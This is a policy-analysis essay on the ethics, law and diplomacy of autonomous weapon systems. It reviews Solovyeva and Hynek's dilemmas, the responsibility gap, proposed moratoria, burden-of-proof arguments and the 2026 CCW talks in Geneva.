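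Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that even if AWS cause no more civilian casualties than human soldiers do, which they consider an optimistic assumption, an increase in the number of wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one. Better machines would make the problem worse, because they would spare more of the attacker's soldiers and so further weaken a deterrent to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, partly so that going to war still puts soldiers' lives at risk. Anyone persuaded by the case for protecting soldiers will find this hard to accept, because the government would be deliberately leaving its own troops in danger.

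Public distaste for the weapons might also restrain governments, but probably not by much. In a survey of nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. But average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

### One-sided war and the end of war

Heyns asks whether a conflict in which only one side has the machines, and robots hunt people on foot, is still "war" or simply one-sided killing. The weaker side cannot inflict casualties on the battlefield, so it may try to inflict them elsewhere. Asaro suggests that civilians in the country that sent the robots could become the next-best targets, and Lin, Bekey and Abney fear that the weaker side would try harder to get nuclear or biochemical weapons. They also think peace would be harder to restore, because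 reconciliation needs human relationships. But diplomats would still negotiate the treaty, so this point is persuasive mainly where machines would have to occupy the defeated country.

The defenders reply that precise machines would make war less destructive, and some hope that war might disappear. One version of this hope relies on Ayoub and Payne's observation that machines do not grasp human aims. Solovyeva and Hynek first list this as a danger to strategy, then cite the same page as a reason for optimism, along with Leveringhaus's remark that super-intelligent machines might help humanity overcome the cultural and material causes of conflict.

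The two uses of the observation are inconsistent. If people still decide what to fight about, as the defenders promised in reply to the fear of losing control, their weapons' lack of grievances has no effect on the causes of war. If machines take over those decisions, their detachment might prevent some wars, but the government has then lost control of its strategy.

In another version, each side sends only robots and loses only money. Lin, Bekey and Abney suggest that states would then stop finding war a desirable way to settle their differences. It is hard to see why, since a war that costs only money ought to be more attractive than one in which people also die. A state whose robots had been beaten would also still have its people, and would probably send them if the matter was important enough.

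### Force, proportionality and inspection

Solovyeva and Hynek's last dilemma takes its title from Kastan's phrase "a lawless zone". The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with UN permission, and the political scientist Denise Garcia argues that AWS could break this norm. Her argument is largely a legal version of the argument that AWS make it easier to go to war. An aggressive war is equally illegal whether people or machines fight it, so the danger is that AWS will make governments more tempted to break the law.

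The objection based on IHL is more specific to autonomy. Heyns argues that applying distinction and proportionality requires human judgement, because the rules involve "subjective estimates of value". Proportionality is probably the harder of the two for a machine. Software might estimate how many civilians are near a bridge, but the military value of destroying the bridge depends on the commander's plan. That value may be high while the enemy is retreating across the bridge and almost nothing an hour later. A commander can enter a value in advance, but an AWS that has lost contact will keep using it even if it is out of date.

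Schmitt replies that lawyers must judge each weapon, and each use of it, case by case. People often use lawful weapons unlawfully, which does not make the weapons illegal. Birnbacher adds that distinction and proportionality are no easier to satisfy in air strikes and long-range attacks. That may be so, but the planners of an air strike normally weigh the harm at a particular target, while the people who launch an AWS may have to weigh it before anyone knows what the target will be.

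Judging weapons case by case requires examining each one, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the Red Cross, says that reviewers of an AWS must have a very high level of confidence that it will operate predictably and reliably once activated. A weapon that learns is especially hard to review because its software may change between approval and use in battle.

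Altmann and Sauer suggest that a state could deliberately deceive inspectors, because an AWS and a remotely operated weapon can look identical from the outside and the state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. Solovyeva and Hynek place this problem under Article 36, where it does not really belong, since a state reviews its own weapons under that article. It is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on outside inspectors. Outsiders also learn little from the national reviews. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, report that no government has yet published such a review for a cyber weapon that uses AI.

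### Who answers for the machine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, and Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Designers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians all contribute to what such a weapon does, but perhaps none of them controls it. Garcia says there will be either no one or too many people to hold accountable. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame soldiers for decisions they barely control. He also could not take seriously the idea of punishing the machine, because punishment is supposed to make the guilty suffer.

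Birnbacher says the claim that nobody is responsible has "an air of triviality", since people program and deploy every machine. Scharre says more precisely that a human is always responsible for launching the weapon, "just not selecting the specific target".

The reply is convincing when the person who launched the weapon intended the result, or sent the weapon into a city knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. It is less convincing when that person could not foresee what happened. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but hits a bus full of civilians.

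*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio 2025) defends the reply even here. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that needs a person only to press the start button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute that nobody designed. He admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a harmful result. But the robots could do nothing until somebody started them, and anyone who starts such a system can foresee that it may make errors. He concludes that a commander who chose to activate an AWS still had control in the relevant sense, and that this narrows the gap without entirely closing it.

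Foreseeing that something may go wrong is much weaker than foreseeing a specific event such as an attack on a bus. Artillery commanders all know that some shells go astray, and we do not usually call them criminals when this happens. General knowledge of a risk makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was too high in the circumstances or they neglected to reduce it. Leveringhaus saw this kind of fault, recklessness, in deploying an unpredictable weapon among civilians.

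Criminal law often requires more than recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, normally requires both intent and knowledge, and that the court declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely accept a risk. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the lawyer Marta Bo examined whether a lower standard would help and found that even this would not be met in most cases where people and machines share the targeting.

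Prosecutors might instead treat whoever launched the weapon like a commander whose troops committed a crime. The Rome Statute holds military commanders liable if they "should have known" what their forces were doing. But Spadaro points out that this doctrine requires a human subordinate who is guilty of the crime, and a weapon is not one. Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning of the harm. Prosecuting someone for failing to stop the attack would not help much either, because Solovyeva and Hynek's AWS operate without supervision, so there may be nobody in a position to stop them.

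A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, because international law treats the conduct of its armed forces as its own. Malik and colleagues therefore conclude that it does not matter who or what carried out the attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that no individual is directly liable for a weapon's unpredictable acts, and proposes in *War Torts* to make states answerable for the resulting harm.

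So the reply still leaves a gap in individual responsibility, which takes two forms. If the person who launched the weapon was reckless, they are to blame, but criminal law may not cover what they did, which legislators could fix. If they took every reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, as with the stray shell. Some philosophers think existing institutions can deal with such cases, while Sparrow considered the lack of anyone to hold responsible an objection to the weapons in itself.

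Public opinion may not help hold the person who launches a weapon accountable. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer's *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025) reports survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous a drone was, the less respondents blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

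## Whether the framework gets past ban or no ban, and who has used it

A foreign minister who has read about Solovyeva and Hynek's six dilemmas would have a good idea of what a vote on an autonomous weapons treaty is about, but would not know how her diplomats should vote. She would know, for instance, that some objections apply only to weapons that learn and others only to weapons that attack people.

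Solovyeva and Hynek do not rank the arguments, set an acceptable rate of error or say what a government should do while the evidence is incomplete. Each dilemma sets an "argument against AWS deployment" beside a counter-argument, so the framework repeats the two-way choice on six smaller questions. Whether to deploy AWS is also a slightly different question from whether to ban them by treaty. The minister could decide that her own army should not deploy AWS and still oppose a ban because she expects other states to cheat. She could also want AWS for her army but support a ban if her neighbours were likely to have more of them.

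Solovyeva and Hynek wanted readers to reach their own "well-informed position", and they left the links between the dilemmas to later research. A newcomer to the subject will learn more from their article than from a case for or against a ban. But anyone who has to decide on a ban needs to know how the dilemmas are linked, because an argument in one often depends on another. For example, Arkin's calm machines improve on soldiers only if they are predictable, and an army that protects its soldiers with machines may end up fighting more wars.

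### "Conventional war is no better"

Solovyeva and Hynek are also less neutral than they set out to be. In the dilemmas about predictability, dehumanisation, depersonalisation and law, they put part of the reply to the critics under a heading of their own, "Biased framing". This suggests, before the reader has seen the reply, that the critics have been unfair. They use no such heading for the defenders, who have the last word in every dilemma. In the conclusion, they complain of "alarmist language" and of Hollywood myths about killer robots.

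Each time, the reply is roughly that conventional war is no better. Other weapons malfunction, soldiers commit atrocities, bombs kill people impersonally, and pilots also find it hard to tell civilians from combatants. This is a good answer to the claim that AWS will do more harm than the alternatives, provided the comparison is accurate, but a weaker answer to the claim that AWS are wrong in themselves. Similarly, a defendant convicted by a coin toss has a legitimate complaint even if local juries are so prejudiced that the coin is right more often.

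The comparison works against the complaint that AWS kill at a distance, since artillery does too. But pointing out that human judgement is often terrible does not address Asaro's complaint that nobody exercises judgement over the killing, since he can agree and still think that a person owes it to the victim to decide.

The comparison becomes relevant again if the critic admits, as Leveringhaus does, that the wrong could be outweighed. Someone then has to say how many lives would be enough, and the article doesn't help with that.

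### Counting the concerns

A minister can at least learn from a survey which concerns are common. For *Working Towards Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Pekarev, a major at the Estonian Military Academy, found 274 articles on AWS in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, and narrowed them to 41 published from 2015 to 2020. Together they raised 22 concerns, with an average of 6.3 per article. Compliance with IHL was the most common, appearing in 33 articles, followed by responsibility in 28, life-and-death decisions in 27 and human control in 25. Unpredictability appeared in only 15.

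Solovyeva and Hynek, by contrast, put unpredictability first and treat it as the concern underlying the rest. Pekarev's count doesn't refute them, because one mention of a concern counted as much as a whole article about it, and a concern that few people name may still be the one on which the others depend. For example, if a machine fires on civilians because its software did something unexpected, most writers will probably call that an IHL problem. Pekarev also counted "predictability" and "reliability" separately from "unpredictability", which lowers the figure for each.

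None of the 22 concerns in Pekarev's survey is about the soldiers who fight beside AWS, unless "safety" covers them, so Solovyeva and Hynek's dilemma about those soldiers is an addition. Pekarev sets out to survey the arguments for and against AWS but counts only concerns, so we can learn little from his figures about the case for AWS. He also assumes that a pre-emptive ban is unrealistic.

None of Solovyeva and Hynek's six dilemmas is about how much human control the law should require. Many writers want "meaningful human control", which means roughly that a person understands the situation and has a practical chance to intervene. Pekarev notes the paradox that a weapon under meaningful control cannot be fully autonomous. Such a weapon therefore falls outside Solovyeva and Hynek's definition of an autonomous weapon. Leaving out the question of human control is a serious omission for the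 minister, because a rule requiring it is one of the main things she might vote for.

Pekarev, following A.-A. Melancon, thinks the debate should centre on the criteria a weapon uses to identify its targets. He argues that once a person has approved the criteria, it no longer matters much who presses the button. Someone like Asaro would disagree, but criteria have the practical advantage that lawmakers can write rules about them.

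### Rules between a ban and nothing

The Polish philosopher Zając rejects a general ban but offers several such rules in *Beyond Deadlock* (2022). He would forbid states to arm AWS with nuclear weapons and forbid non-state groups to have AWS. He would place moratoria on AWS that attack people, weapons that learn during combat, miniature AWS that terrorists could smuggle, and machines that take over posts higher up the chain of command. He prefers renewable moratoria to permanent bans in most cases because nobody knows whether engineers will eventually make AWS comply with IHL.

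The moratorium on attacking people would have the largest effect. AWS could still attack tanks, warships, aircraft and anything a human commander had explicitly marked. According to Zając, most military vehicles remain lawful targets even when the people inside are incapacitated, and a warship surrenders in ways a machine can recognise. The machine would therefore seldom have to judge whether a person on foot was surrendering. Zając believes armies would keep most of the military advantage and calls the loss "a small price to pay".

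It would protect dignity less, because the crew of a tank would still die without anyone having chosen them. The military disadvantage may also seem greater than it did in 2022. The drones in the reported Ukrainian test killed two soldiers, and an army that relies on small drones to stop infantry may not want to give up that use.

Several of Zając's measures match objections that Solovyeva and Hynek collected. The moratorium on learning partly addresses the worry about unpredictability, and the one on command posts partly addresses the fear of losing control of a war. Zając does not use their framework, but his proposals suggest how a policymaker could use it. Many objections in the dilemmas apply only to some AWS, and each is a reason for a rule about those AWS. Some of these rules would be hard to enforce, and Zając admits that inspectors would struggle to detect a weapon that learns in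 combat.

Zając also describes two much stricter options. One is a regional ban, modelled on the Treaty of Pelindaba, under which 43 African states had renounced nuclear weapons by August 2022. He thinks Latin America is the most promising region, because 13 of its 20 states already supported a general ban. A regional ban would not protect its members from an outsider with AWS, but it could prevent an arms race between neighbours. He thinks even a twenty-year delay would be worthwhile.

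The other option is a promise of no first use, which he would keep in reserve in case AWS came to dominate the battlefield before they could comply with IHL. States would build AWS but use them only against an enemy who had used them first. A threatened state would find this easier to accept than a ban because it would not have to fear being defenceless.

A no-first-use rule would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to nuclear ones. Everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but it may be impossible to tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target, so each side could accuse the other of having started. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, discuss a case from Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a link to an operator. The manufacturer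 said that a human stays in the loop, and Solovyeva and Hynek note that it is hard to verify afterwards how such a weapon was operating.

### Who has to prove what

If the minister considers all these options and still finds the arguments evenly matched, she needs to know which side should prevail. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an opponent of a ban divides the burden of proof between the two sides.

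Those who oppose a ban bear the burden of proof on compliance with IHL. That burden is heavy for any particular weapon, which must pass tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of its use, and the author suspects that many designs will fail. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that no AWS could ever comply. The author's example is an uncrewed fighter that operates inside airspace closed to civilian traffic and attacks only enemy aircraft. There are no civilians there, and the crew of a modern warplane can surrender only by bailing out.

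On every other argument, those who want a ban have the burden of proof. They are asking governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens, to give up what may be a large military advantage. The case for a ban must therefore rest on values that nearly everyone accepts and on standards that we also apply to other weapons. The second requirement is a more careful version of the reply that conventional war is no better.

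The author concludes that ban advocates have not yet met their burden of proof. Terrorists and tyrants would ignore a ban, since they already ignore the law. People who fear more frequent wars assume that governments are held back mainly by casualties, but there are other restraints. The author also argues that lawful treatment already respects the dignity of enemy combatants as far as is possible in a war, and that showing them mercy may endanger others.

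Solovyeva and Hynek's framework lacks a rule of this kind, which would let the minister act while the dispute is unresolved. But the rule favours opponents of a ban partly because it treats a ban as a sacrifice. The author says that telling Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea not to develop a military capability asks them to accept a substantial risk. That is true if their enemies go on developing it. A treaty that also bound their enemies might make them safer, if inspectors could enforce it. The size of the sacrifice therefore depends largely on verification, which is a serious problem for ban advocates because a state could easily deceive inspectors about a weapon's software.

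The fighter example refutes only the claim that IHL rules out every AWS. It is still compatible with a treaty that allows AWS in closed airspace and forbids them on a village road.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have recently moved towards a treaty of this mixed kind but have not committed to one. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states party to the CCW agreed to start work on "an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and continue it over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, a Swiss diplomat, said the process should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states could permit but regulate. If the talks follow that plan, few governments will have to choose between banning all AWS and banning none.

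They will instead face a choice between binding and voluntary rules. Most states arrived wanting a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision needed consensus. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate" the instrument. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the outcome "watered-down" and complained that it set no clear path to a binding agreement.

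The six dilemmas are little help in choosing between a binding rule and a voluntary one, because Solovyeva and Hynek ask whether deployment is defensible, not what a binding rule would add. The outcome also suggests that Zając was optimistic to expect little or no opposition from the great powers to his milder measures, since states that argue over a verb may not agree quickly on a moratorium.

### From neutrality to a position

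The 2018 article seems to have had little influence on other writers. Pekarev's review, published three years later on almost the same subject, does not cite it, and he wrote that a comprehensive account of the main concerns was still lacking. He does cite Hynek and Solovyeva's later article, *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), for the view that the CCW is an appropriate forum for negotiation. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, published during the war in Ukraine, still urged states to move beyond a "ban or bust" mentality, the same two-way choice that the 2018 article had called for getting past.

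Solovyeva and Hynek made more use of the material. Their 2021 article examines how weaponised AI becomes embedded in ethics and law and affects both. They published a book, *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. They also wrote an encyclopedia entry, *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, on the weapons' definition, military uses and legal questions. Their 2023 article repeats much of the 2018 discussion of definitions, including the long list of alternative names for AWS, but uses it to support an argument.

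Solovyeva and Hynek set out to explain why the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 that grew to almost two hundred organisations, had not won a ban after ten years. Earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each won a ban in much less than a decade.

They start from "securitization", a term in security studies for presenting an issue as a threat to survival that calls for emergency measures. They argue that the campaign took this too far. It recruited so many activists, experts and celebrities that its account of the weapons became inconsistent and emotional, and it tied the issue to other causes and to science fiction images. The public came to picture the Terminator, which made it easier for governments to dismiss the campaign's demand. Stigma worked against landmines because they were simple, but AWS are too complex for the same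 approach.

Solovyeva and Hynek say they do not oppose a ban or question the campaign's ethical goals. But they end by asking whether it is time for an expert-led debate with a "less ambitious" aim that most states could agree on. This position is less neutral than the one they took in 2018, although their earlier complaints about alarmism and Hollywood already hinted at it.

In 2023, Solovyeva and Hynek also accept McFarland's claim that a machine's behaviour originates in its developers' minds, and they put "decides" and "selects" in quotation marks when they write about machines. In 2018, they had presented the claim only as part of the counter-argument about predictability.

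Their 2018 definition allowed a weapon with fixed software to count as an AWS, but the 2023 version excludes any weapon that follows a "script", however complicated, and requires AI that can adapt to its situation. The new definition settles the status of the loitering munitions that the earlier article ignored. Solovyeva and Hynek exclude the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars, because it follows a script and attacks equipment, but Zając thinks it is plausibly an AWS.

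Solovyeva and Hynek say that the countries leading in the technology avoid pressure by exploiting the gap between the campaign's picture of the weapons and the real ones. They cite a 2018 Russian proposal to define fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". They do not mention that their own definition from the same year, which described machines free of human control or supervision, was nearly as narrow.

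Solovyeva and Hynek's explanation of the campaign's failure is plausible but hard to test. AWS may be more complicated than landmines, and they appear in more films, but they may also matter far more to the strongest armies. Three successes and one failure are too few cases to show which difference mattered. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans also concluded those treaties outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China, so no great power could block them.

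The events in Geneva fit this simpler explanation better. Most governments came to the conference in favour of binding rules, which would be unlikely if talk of killer robots had made the cause easy to dismiss. The resistance came from countries that have the technology.
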